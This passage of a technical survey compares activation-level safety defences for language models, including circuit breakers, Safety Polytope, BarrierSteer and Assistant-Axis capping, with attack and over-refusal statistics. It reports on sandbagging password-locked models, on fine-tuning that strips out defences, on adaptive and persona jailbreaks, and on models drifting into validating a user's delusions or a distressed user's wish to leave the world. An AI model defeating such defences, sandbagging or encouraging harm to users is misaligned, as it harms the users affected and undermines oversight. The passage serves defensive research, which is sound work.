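That analysis tested the premise behind the argument from outputs, that a harmful answer always comes from the same recognizable states. The team trained a small classifier on the model's activations for the original circuit-breaker and retain sets. It separated harmful from harmless tokens with 99.9% accuracy on single exchanges it had not trained on. They then took the harmful answer at the end of each of the five conversations, kept its wording fixed, and varied how many of the earlier turns the model read first. The share of the answer's tokens that the classifier labelled harmful usually dropped sharply once the model read even one earlier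 turn. When the model read the whole conversation, the classifier labelled most of the tokens harmless. Because the wording was fixed, the difference came entirely from the context. Five conversations can't show how common this is, but they are enough to refute the premise.

The released models also rejected more harmless requests than the first results suggested. Zou and colleagues had found that refusals on 500 harmless WildChat prompts rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. They counted gibberish as refusal, which is correct for this method, and noted that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%. But few everyday prompts are close to the line between harmless and harmful.

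*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, which resemble jailbreaks in form. The original Llama-3 answered 92.0% of them, while the released circuit-breaker model answered only 52.4%. Both models answered about 85% of the XSTest prompts, probably because the circuit-breaker model had been trained on those prompts as part of its retain set.

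Yousefpour and colleagues also trained circuit breakers with their own set-up. Their Llama-3 version answered 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and its average attack success was 8.6%, close to the released model's 8.0%. Rerouting therefore doesn't have to cause over-refusal on this scale. But their training data came partly from WildJailbreak, including its harmless prompts, so the good score may partly reflect training on similar prompts, as with XSTest. Which harmless prompts a model still answers seems to depend on the retain set. The retrained Mistral answered more of the harmless prompts than the released version (97.6% compared with 82.0%), but its average attack success was also higher (19.2% compared with 11.7%).

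Broken text also makes attacks hard to score. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the released Llama-3 model on 41 harmful requests and scored the answers with two automated judges. The HarmBench judge counted 90% of the attacks as successful, and the StrongREJECT judge counted 29%. Simko and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to answers that start as though they will help and then become incoherent, because the HarmBench judge tends to rate an answer by its opening. A study's choice of judge can therefore determine whether circuit breakers appear to have failed.

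### Giving harmful states a destination

Simko and colleagues traced some of the method's weaknesses to its loss. They compared it with an older loss for teaching networks to place unlike items far apart. For such a pair, and leaving aside a constant factor, that older loss is

max(0, m − d)

where d is the distance between the two items and m is a margin beyond which the training stops pushing. If d is 1 minus the cosine similarity and m is 1, this becomes max(0, 1 − (1 − cos)) = max(0, cos), which is exactly the rerouting loss. The "items" here are the old and new versions of a single harmful state. The loss pushes these two apart, but nothing in it separates the new harmful states from harmless ones or gathers the harmful ones together.

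Their replacement is a triplet loss, so called because it compares three states. For a harmful text it is

ReLU( d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m )

where p is the average of the new harmful states in the batch. If h′ is at distance 2 from p and distance 5 from h, and m is 4, the loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. It reaches zero only when the new state is closer to p than to its old position by at least 4. A matching term keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from p. In one version, Simko and colleagues also trained against disturbances of the model's internal states, which brought out harmful behaviour that plain requests did not.

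That version cut the StrongREJECT judge's figure for the 41 requests from 29% to 5%. The HarmBench judge's figure fell only from 90% to 76%, so the dispute over broken text remained. Against the stronger of two text-only attacks, HarmBench's figure was 13.8% with circuit breakers, 3.8% with that version, and 0% with the version trained without the disturbances. General capability was about the same as the original model's. Mistral remained more vulnerable than Llama-3 under the new loss. The new loss moves harmful states toward a shared target, p, but p is only an average of disrupted states, so it need not produce a good answer. Simko and colleagues warn that their models, too, may write incoherent text when they mistake a harmless prompt for a harmful one.

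Yousefpour and colleagues had earlier tried to move harmful states towards refusal. Their method, RepBend, rewards the distance between the old and new activations on harmful text. It also rewards similarity among the activations on harmful prompts, because they reasoned that refusals are much alike. Two more terms keep the model's activations and output probabilities on safe text close to the original ones. Eight attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 3.1% of the time on average, compared with 34.0% for the original model, and the model answered as many harmless WildJailbreak prompts as the retrained circuit breakers did. A refusal is more useful than gibberish, but the model still wrote random tokens when a test pushed it past the refusal.

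RepBend may reduce capability more than its first evaluation showed. Yousefpour and colleagues reported that the average score on eight capability tests fell from 67.1 to 65.9. When Simko and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 version, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 75.4 to 49.1. The circuit-breaker model still scored 75.4. An average over many tests can hide damage to a single skill, so each skill needs to be tested separately when a method alters every computation in the later layers.

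### A defence that other people can retrain

Storing the defence in the weights has an advantage for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can leave out a separate filter, whereas circuit breakers come with the model. However, users can also train the model further, which could remove the defence.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the protection survives further training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and tested them on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Circuit breakers suppressed this knowledge about as well as removing the subject from the training data. The team then trained the models further on WikiText, a benign collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit-breaking "rapidly becomes ineffective" after such training, while the models that had never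 learned the subject did not improve at it. A company that trains an open model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection unintentionally.

Circuit breakers did have an advantage when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models that had never learned the subject could still read the passage and answer correctly, but circuit breakers largely prevented this. Models with both defences resisted the attacks best overall. But neither defence worked, alone or together, when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further and also gave them a passage containing the answer.

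A different experiment found much stronger resistance to further training. Researchers who study hidden abilities build test models that perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a fixed change to the activations that recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary model of this kind. When the researchers added circuit-breaking to the password lock, the same change made performance slightly worse (a recovery of −11%), and further training recovered no more than 19%. The two studies differ in models, tasks and training, so neither result settles how durable rerouting is in general. *Reference-Grafting* limits its claim to fixed changes and acknowledges that attacks fitted to each input do break circuit breakers.

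The explanation offered there also shows how much rerouting differs from projection. Before rerouting, the locked and unlocked states differed along a consistent direction, so one fixed change could turn one into the other. Rerouting broke that pattern, so there is no single vector to add back. By contrast, a projection that subtracts 3w from an activation is easy to reverse by adding 3w back, if someone has recorded the step.

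Circuit breakers also reached the public in a commercial model. Several of the method's inventors worked at Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems. In July 2024, Gray Swan's *Systems online* (2024) announced Cygnet, a model based on Llama-3 that the public could use free on a web page and software developers could pay to access. Cygnet combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. In tests by Zou and colleagues, attacks on it succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it scored higher than the original Llama-3 on both capability measures.

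Gray Swan now advertises a product called Cygnal for protecting AI systems in use, which "classifies and blocks" hostile inputs and unsafe outputs. Many of the company's potential customers rent models from other companies and cannot change the weights, so they could install a filter around the model but not circuit breakers. Selling a filter therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Gray Swan lost faith in circuit breakers.

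## Safety polytope and BarrierSteer: projection onto a learned safe set

Circuit breakers push harmful states away from where they were but set no target for where they should end up. Two other systems learn a set of safe activations, then move any activation outside that set back towards it while the model writes. Chen and colleagues built the Safety Polytope (SaP), which encloses the safe activations with flat boundaries. *BarrierSteer*, by Tran and colleagues, allows curved boundaries and uses a fast method from control theory to compute the move. Neither system changes the model's weights, and both are much closer to projection in the strict sense than circuit breakers are.

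### Learning a polytope from labelled activations

A polytope is a region with flat faces, like a cube. It contains the points that satisfy several half-space constraints at once, and each constraint contributes one face, or facet. Suppose the constraints in two dimensions are h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 1. The state (5, 0.5) breaks only the first, and its nearest safe point is (2, 0.5). The state (5, 3) breaks both, and its nearest safe point is the corner (2, 1).

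SaP learns the 4,096 weights that pick out incitement to violence, because nobody can write them by hand. Chen and colleagues attacked each model, used an automated judge to label its answers safe or unsafe, and recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token. Each token took the label of its whole answer, so even a word like "of" counted as unsafe if it appeared in a harmful answer.

One natural safe set would be the smallest convex region containing all the safe activations. But the running time of the standard algorithm for finding it grows as N^(d/2) for N points in d dimensions, which for 4,096 dimensions means N²⁰⁴⁸. Chen and colleagues therefore treated the problem as classification. A layer they call the concept encoder first turns the activation h into a longer list f of 16,384 numbers, and a penalty during training keeps most of these at or near zero. The violation of constraint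 k is then

v_k = φ_k·f − ξ_k

where training sets both the weights φ_k and the threshold ξ_k. A state is safe if no v_k is above zero. With a safety margin m, the main part of the training loss is

- for a safe state, the sum over all k of max(0, m + v_k)
- for an unsafe state, max(0, m − v_z), where z is the one facet assigned to it

Let m be 1. A safe state with violations of −3 and −0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, because it lies too close to the second facet. An unsafe state with violations of 2 and −4, assigned to the first facet, has a loss of zero. A safe state has to satisfy every constraint, but an unsafe one needs to violate only one, so different facets can learn to detect different harms. To keep one facet from being assigned all the unsafe states, training sometimes reassigns an unsafe state to another facet that it also violates.

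The facets are flat in the encoder's space of 16,384 features, but the encoder sets negative values to zero, which can bend the boundaries in the original activation space. The safe set in the original space may therefore not be convex, so a state may have more than one nearest safe point.

### How SaP moves a state

Before the model produces each token, SaP checks the constraints and leaves the activation alone if they all hold. If one fails, it takes 100 small downhill steps on

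‖h − h₀‖₁ + λᵤ Σ max(0, v_k) + λₛ Σ min(0, v_k)

where h₀ is the original activation and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The first term keeps h close to h₀, the second penalizes broken constraints, and the third rewards positions deeper inside the safe set. The model then computes its remaining layers from the result. Because the loss only penalizes violations, the search can end with some of them still in place.

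The weights also determine whether the search favors nearby points. For Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues set λᵤ to 4 and λₛ to 0.0001, so going beyond the boundary gains almost nothing. For Qwen2-1.5B, they set λᵤ to 10 and λₛ to 5,000, so going deeper into the safe set can outweigh a great deal of added distance, and the result is hardly a projection to the nearest safe point.

### What the facets respond to

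The training data labeled answers only as safe or unsafe, not by type of harm. To see whether the facets had still specialized, Chen and colleagues trained a polytope on BeaverTails, a collection of 330,000 annotated sentences covering 14 categories of harm, and measured how much each facet's violations revealed about each category. Without the concept encoder, one facet tracked eight categories almost equally well. Adding the encoder meant that strong links were more often between one facet and a single category.

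They also masked particular words in sentences about child abuse and watched how the facets' responses changed. One facet reacted mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. In sentences about terrorism, some facets reacted to one concept and others to several. These are selected examples, and many of the other facets rarely detected a violation in the training data. An operator could learn something from which facet fired, but the polytope as a whole can't be read as a list of harms.

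### SaP in its own tests

Chen and colleagues tested three models against nine attacks, one of them adaptive. For each model, they trained SaP on the three most effective non-adaptive attacks. SaP reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. On Qwen2 with SaP, eight attacks succeeded less than 1.5% of the time, but the adaptive one succeeded 100% of the time, as it had without SaP.

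Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, changed by at most 0.1 points. But under many of the attacks, Ministral wrote incoherent text when SaP steered it. Circuit breakers also sometimes stopped a harmful answer without producing a usable one.

In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, classifying states accurately was not enough to repair them. They trained an ordinary neural network of about the same size as the polytope to classify activations, then steered with it instead. On Ministral, the network was more accurate than the polytope (92.9% compared with 90.8%), but steering with it left average attack success at about 41%, and one attack succeeded more often than with no defence (74.3% compared with 48.3%).

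### Control barrier functions

*BarrierSteer* approaches the move differently, using a tool that engineers developed to keep robots and other machines out of trouble. A control barrier function b assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a car driving towards a wall, b could be the distance to the wall in metres. Braking only when b reaches zero would be too late, so the rule limits how fast b may fall:

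db/dt ≥ −αb

Here α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, a car 10 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 5 metres per second, a car 2 metres away at up to 1 metre per second, and a car at the wall not at all. If the state starts inside the safe set, b never falls below b(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks over time but stays positive. If the state starts outside, b is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the state must move back toward the safe set, and must do so faster the farther out it is.

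The rule is also easy to compute with. Let u be the state's velocity and ∇b the gradient, which lists how strongly b responds to a small change in each coordinate. The rate of change of b is ∇b·u, so the rule becomes

∇b·u ≥ −αb

This constraint is linear in u even when the boundary of the safe set is curved, so the permitted velocities form a half-space. Finding the permitted velocity nearest to the original one is the same half-space projection as before, applied to velocity instead of position.

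Barrier functions can also be used for blocking. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* describes a learned barrier that detects and filters harmful queries as a conversation develops.

### One step of BarrierSteer

There is no formula for how close a state is to a harmful answer, so Tran and colleagues learn the barriers from data. By default they use four, each a five-layer neural network that turns an activation into one number. The training loss, much like SaP's, pushes every barrier to be positive on each safe state and at least one to be clearly negative on each unsafe state. The data came from 320 harmful requests under nine types of attack, which gave about 2.75 million labelled token activations per model.

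Text has no continuous velocity, so BarrierSteer uses the difference between the activations of the current and previous tokens, u₀ = h_t − h_(t−1). If any barrier is negative at h_t, it looks for the u that minimizes

‖u − u₀‖²

subject to ∇b_k(h_t)·u + αb_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k. This is a quadratic programme, a standard kind of problem with a squared distance to minimize and linear constraints to satisfy. The corrected activation is h_(t−1) + u. A larger α means a stronger correction.

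Solving such a programme for every flagged token takes time, so the default version first merges the barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κb_k(h))

B is never higher than the lowest barrier, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that every constraint holds. The constant κ controls how closely B follows the lowest barrier. For barriers of 1 and 2, B is 0.69 when κ is 1 and almost exactly 1 when κ is 10. With only one constraint left, the programme has a direct solution. Writing g for ∇B(h_t),

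u* = u₀ + [max(0, −αB − g·u₀) / ‖g‖²] g

The earlier half-space example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2, has the barrier b(h) = 2 − w·h. At h_t = (3, 4), the barrier is −3. Suppose the previous token's activation was (1, 1), inside the safe set with a score of 1.4, and α is 0.1. The model's move is (2, 3), which raises the score by 3.6, but the rule requires the score to fall by at least 0.3. The correction therefore subtracts 3.9w, and the new state is (0.66, 0.88), with a score of 1.1. Plain projection would have put the state on the boundary, at (1.2, 1.6).

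But if the previous activation was already unsafe, say (2, 3.5) with a score of 4, the rule again requires a fall of only 0.3. The corrected state then scores 3.7, still far above the threshold of 2.

On Qwen2-1.5B, the direct formula took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 33.8 for solving the quadratic programme and 190.7 for SaP's 100 steps. Generating a full set of answers took 35.3 seconds without a defence, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP.

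### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem in *BarrierSteer* has two main assumptions: the barriers are smooth, and the difference between consecutive activations approximates the state's motion well. The update then satisfies ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0. A state inside the merged safe set stays inside. For a state outside it, the violation V = −B shrinks:

V(after) ≤ e^(−α) V(before)

With α at 0.1, each step removes at least 9.5% of the violation, so as much as 37% could remain after ten steps. With α at 0.01, it could take 100 steps to reach the same 37%. The bound on the remaining violation never reaches zero, and Tran and colleagues confirm that one step may not bring the state inside the safe set. *ODESteer*, another method that steers by a barrier function, takes several steps.

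The second assumption is questionable for text because activations can jump from one token to the next, whereas a car moves smoothly. The published algorithm also measures the barrier at the current token's activation but steps from the previous token's, while the proof treats the two activations as one state. The theorem therefore applies only to the extent that the approximation holds.

Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the activation relative to the learned barrier, not directly to the text. A barrier trained on a finite set of answers can score a dangerous state as safe, and the layers after the correction can still turn a state that scores as safe into harmful text. The first version of the paper claimed provable guarantees on safe behaviour, but the revised version states that the method does not give a worst-case safety guarantee.

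### Attack results on four models

Tran and colleagues tested four small open models on 80 harmful requests held out of training. The nine static attacks were of the same types as those in the training data, so their results show how well the barriers handle new requests under familiar attacks. The adaptive attack was of a type not in the training data. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | SaP | BarrierSteer |
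|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, static | 19.5% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, adaptive | 70.0% | 56.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B, static | 51.2% | 30.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% |
| Ministral-8B, adaptive | 74.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, static | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, adaptive | 72.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, static | 23.9% | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
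| Qwen2-1.5B, adaptive | 62.0% | 49.3% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all static attacks on all four models, including every one on Gemma in every run. Its results against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent on Llama-2 to poor on Gemma, where the attack succeeded 53% of the time. That rate has a standard deviation of 23 points across runs, so it is compatible with no improvement.

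On Llama-2, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly also cut the success rate of adaptive attacks, to 2%. But the reminder raised the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 41.6% to 68%, while BarrierSteer raised it only to 43.4%.

SaP did far worse here than in its original tests. Adaptive attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 76% of the time, where Chen and colleagues had reported 2%. Tran and colleagues point out that some earlier evaluations tested on requests that also appeared in training, which would make any learned defence look better than it is. They also used the same SaP steering weights for every model, whereas Chen and colleagues had tuned them for each one. Varying the main weight on Gemma made little difference, but they report no such check for the other three models. They also trained a new version of the circuit breakers, using the same 320 requests as the barriers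 instead of the original datasets. The table compares methods given the same data, and both baselines might do better with the data and settings their inventors chose.

The strength of BarrierSteer itself also varied. Tran and colleagues say that all the main results use α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 match those they report elsewhere for α = 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Ministral, 18.7% on Llama-2 and 73% on Gemma, which is slightly above Gemma's rate with no defence. For Gemma and Llama-2, the setting in the main results gave the lowest adaptive attack success of the seven they tried.

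### Does the model stay useful?

Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer preserves performance on both MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is roughly true for three of the models. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 74.2% to 73.7%, Llama-2's did not change, and Ministral lost less than two points on each test. On a wider set of four tests, Gemma lost at most one point on each.

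On Qwen2-1.5B, the GSM8K score fell by almost half, from 24.9% to 13.0%, while MMLU stayed at 55.7%. A GSM8K problem takes many tokens of working, and a bad correction to any of them can spoil the result, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter.

An overly strong correction probably doesn't explain the low score, since the score was just as low when α was only 0.001. SaP and two simpler steering methods also reduced it to between 12.4% and 13.1%, whereas circuit breakers and the written reminder did not reduce it. Such similar losses from different corrections suggest a shared cause, perhaps in how the experiments applied steering to this model. Tran and colleagues don't explain the losses.

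Stronger corrections do bring costs of their own. For Qwen2-1.5B the sweep looks like this:

| Strength α | Adaptive attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 66.5% | 45.9% | 11.4% |
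| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Going from 0.01 to 0.2 cuts the success rate of adaptive attacks by 20 points but raises refusals of harmless prompts by 37 points. The range of acceptable settings can also end abruptly. On Ministral, going from 0.1 to 0.2 raised refusals from 21% to 68% and cut the average GSM8K score from 62.6% to 10.3%, with large differences between runs. Llama-2 tolerated stronger settings much better, while on Gemma no setting brought adaptive attack success below 53%. An operator would have to repeat the sweep for each model and include an adaptive attack.

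The refusals probably reflect the training data. All the examples came from responses to harmful requests, and a safety-trained model's safe responses to such requests are usually refusals. The learned safe set may therefore consist largely of refusing states. If so, a strong enough push into it turns a harmless answer into a refusal, which has the same effect on the user as blocking.

A second experiment fits this explanation. Tran and colleagues trained 14 separate barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm in the WildGuardMix dataset, and tested each on all 14 categories. The model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts without a defence and to 5.7% with the copyright barrier alone. A barrier that had learned only about copyright is unlikely to have had such a large effect, so it had probably learned the general difference between complying and refusing.

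Merging all 14 barriers cut the rate to 0.86%, but the value of κ makes this figure hard to interpret. When K barriers have similar values, B lies below them by about ln(K)/κ. This gap is about 0.01 in the main experiment (4 barriers, κ = 100) but about 264 here (14 barriers, κ = 0.01). Once a single barrier turns negative, the formula therefore scores the state as extremely unsafe, and the correction can be huge. With κ at 50, the rate was 7.6%. The low figure may therefore be due as much to the size of the correction as to combining what the barriers learned. The experiment also did not measure refusals of harmless prompts or loss of ability.

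### Flat or curved boundaries

Tran and colleagues credit much of their method's advantage over SaP to its curved boundaries. When they replaced the 14 neural barriers with linear ones and merged them in the same way, the harmful rate rose from 0.86% to 2.89%, so the linear barriers still removed most of the original 22.8%. How the defence computes the move also matters, since using a learned barrier only to trigger a fixed push protected Gemma much less. Curved boundaries alone aren't enough, because the ordinary classifier that steered so badly in the SaP experiments had them too.

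The number of flat boundaries, or facets, a safe set needs seems to depend on the features it uses. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. They replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, and can rebuild the activation from that list. They grouped the unsafe examples by similarity and used the centre of each group as the starting point for one facet. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, two facets worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. One category needed three, and one had no result.

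On Qwen2-1.5B, where this could be compared with random starting positions, the best number of facets fell from between 5 and 25 to between 2 and 5. The simpler sets were sometimes less accurate. For child abuse, accuracy fell from 93.1% with five randomly started facets to 83.3% with two.

Uehara and colleagues also tried other shapes. Their cone constraint has a tip a, an axis φ of length 1 and an opening angle α, measured from the axis. With z as the list of features, a state is unsafe if

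(z − a)·φ − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0

which means that the direction from the tip to z lies within α of the axis. Put the tip at (0, 0) and the axis along (1, 0), and let α be 60°. The state (3, 4) scores 3 − 5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and is unsafe. The state (2, 4) scores 2 − 4.47 × 0.5 = −0.24 and is safe, although a flat boundary through the tip at right angles to the axis would have flagged it. At 90° the cone becomes exactly that flat boundary.

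A single model trained on all the categories together, with 36 constraints, reached 95.6% accuracy with cones and 94.0% with flat facets. Part of that gap came from the flat facets' uneven scaling, which the cone formula corrects automatically. Nine of the 36 cones opened all the way to 90°. Cylinders did worse than flat facets on the smaller model, and in the joint training 27 of the 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero.

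These results cover only classification, since Uehara and colleagues did not steer with the cones or attack them. A cone could make steering harder because the safe set, now everything outside the cone, is not convex. A state on the cone's axis is equally close to the boundary on every side, so there is no longer a single nearest safe point to move it to.

High accuracy on BeaverTails may not predict practical performance, even for plain blocking. Uehara and colleagues tried a flat polytope as a filter for Qwen2-1.5B on 482 prompts. It raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

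## Activation capping and feature clamping: holding chosen quantities within limits

SaP and BarrierSteer learned their safe sets from answers a judge had labelled safe or unsafe. A simpler defence picks one quantity inside the model and keeps it within limits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with a quantity that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual character. They found this quantity without labels for harm.

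### One direction from 275 characters

A language model learns from novels, sermons and forum arguments, so it can continue a text in almost any voice. Later training makes a helpful AI assistant the default voice. To find where this Assistant lies among the other characters, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and leviathan. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 240 questions under five different instructions per role, giving 1,200 answers per role from each model. An automated judge selected the answers in which the model took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get the role's vector.

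The team then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the characters varied most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to sober professionals such as analysts and reviewers. On a scale where the roles span 0 to 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The characters also differed in other ways, and accounting for 70% of the variation among them took between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model.

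For their interventions, Lu and colleagues used a closely related direction that is easier to reproduce in other models. At each layer, they subtracted the average role vector from the default Assistant's average activation to get the Assistant Axis. Like the harm direction μ₁ − μ₀, this axis is a difference between two means, in this case those of the default Assistant and the other roles.

Pushing activations along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. After a push away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Harder pushes often produced mystical, poetic prose regardless of the question.

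### Drift in conversation

Models also move along the axis without any push. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, another AI model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them much further away.

In one longer case, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen hedged carefully at first but ended up telling the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama came to present itself as a distressed user's companion, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

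A model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, which in turn depends on the conversation so far. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A model that has drifted can also recover. After one jailbreak had put Qwen in the role of an insider-trading broker, a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

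Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening exchanges in various roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Openings further from the Assistant end led to more harmful answers, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

### How the cap works

Let v be the Assistant Axis at some layer, scaled to length 1, and let τ be the lowest value allowed along it. Activation capping replaces the activation h as follows:

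h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If h·v is below τ, the minimum is the negative of the shortfall, and subtracting it raises h·v to exactly τ, so the cap is a lower limit despite its name.

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2, the activation (1, 0.5) has a component of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 along v. The minimum is therefore min(1 − 2, 0) = −1, and the new activation is (1, 0.5) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 1.3), whose component along v is 0.96 + 1.04 = 2. The activation (3, 4) has a component of 5, which is already above τ, so it is unchanged. The capping formula is the half-space formula with the inequality reversed, so activation capping at a single layer is a projection in the strict sense.

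Capping only one layer did not have a useful effect. Each layer has its own axis, and the best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80 at every token.

Lu and colleagues set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded over 912,000 answers, some from the Assistant and some from other characters. They add that this is roughly the average for ordinary Assistant answers. These descriptions are hard to reconcile if the percentile is counted up from the role-playing end, since Assistant answers lie near the other end. If the floor is near the Assistant's average, a large share of ordinary activations must fall below it, and the cap would act far more often than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic, which ran one of the two fellowship programmes behind the research, says in its summary that the intervention acts only when activations leave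 their normal range.

### The jailbreak and capability tests

The main test used 1,100 jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm. Each combined an instruction to play a character likely to comply, such as a tax evader or a cyberbully, with a question for that character. Without a defence, 65.3% to 88.5% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues report that capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Both figures are relative, so a 60% cut from rates in that range would still leave 26% to 35% of the attempts successful.

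Lu and colleagues tested whether the cap reduced performance on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU-Pro for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They report no loss of performance at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that holding a model to its professional manner might weaken its softer skills.

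These results probably overstate the cap's benefits somewhat, because the team tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the one that did best on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. It also added up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The team also replayed the troubling conversations with the cap in place. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognized the other user's messages as signs of serious distress.

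### Is the Assistant end the safe end?

The axis is constructed without reference to harm. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Developers train the Assistant to be helpful as well as harmless, so its end of the axis might just correspond to following instructions.

The conversations are evidence against that reading. In the delusion case, the model that had left the Assistant end agreed with everything the user wanted to hear, while the capped model held back from doing so. Conversations that opened near the Assistant end also very rarely led to harmful answers. The axis has benign associations even in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind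 or helpful, and as having supportive jobs such as therapist.

The jailbreak test is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of its questions are harmless outside the role-play. One asks the model, playing a tax evader, for good ways to reduce overhead costs. Qwen recommended shell companies when in character, but when pushed towards the Assistant it recommended negotiating with suppliers, which is a good answer to the question as worded. Without the role-play instruction, the models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model dropping its role rather than becoming more reluctant to cause harm.

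When the question itself was plainly harmful, the model could still comply under the same push. Asked as a trafficker how to identify targets, Qwen gave bland recruitment advice that still mentioned finding people who "may be vulnerable". That answer came from a constant push along the axis, not from the cap, but it shows that an assistant's tone doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

The Assistant end seems to represent the model's default character, which is only as safe as its training has made it. Capping should help when an attack or a conversation changes that character. It should help much less when the Assistant would grant a harmful request anyway, and Lu and colleagues measured success rates only for jailbreaks that work through a persona.

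### Clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature

The Assistant Axis took hundreds of thousands of role-played answers to find. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Uehara and colleagues used in their polytopes, supplies thousands of candidate directions at once. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of features, and σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder has a direction d_j for each feature j. It multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the results to get the copy ĥ. Training needs no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature does.

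To clamp feature j, one replaces its value z_j with a constant c and decodes. The copy is never perfect, so one also adds back the original copying error, h − ĥ. Everything except the clamped feature then cancels:

h′ = h + (c − z_j) d_j

Clamping a refusal feature to a high constant makes the largest changes to the tokens that have least to do with refusal. Suppose c is 12. The feature might already have the value 9 on a token in the middle of a refusal, so the clamp adds 3d_j. Its value is probably 0 on a token in a recipe, so the clamp adds 12d_j.

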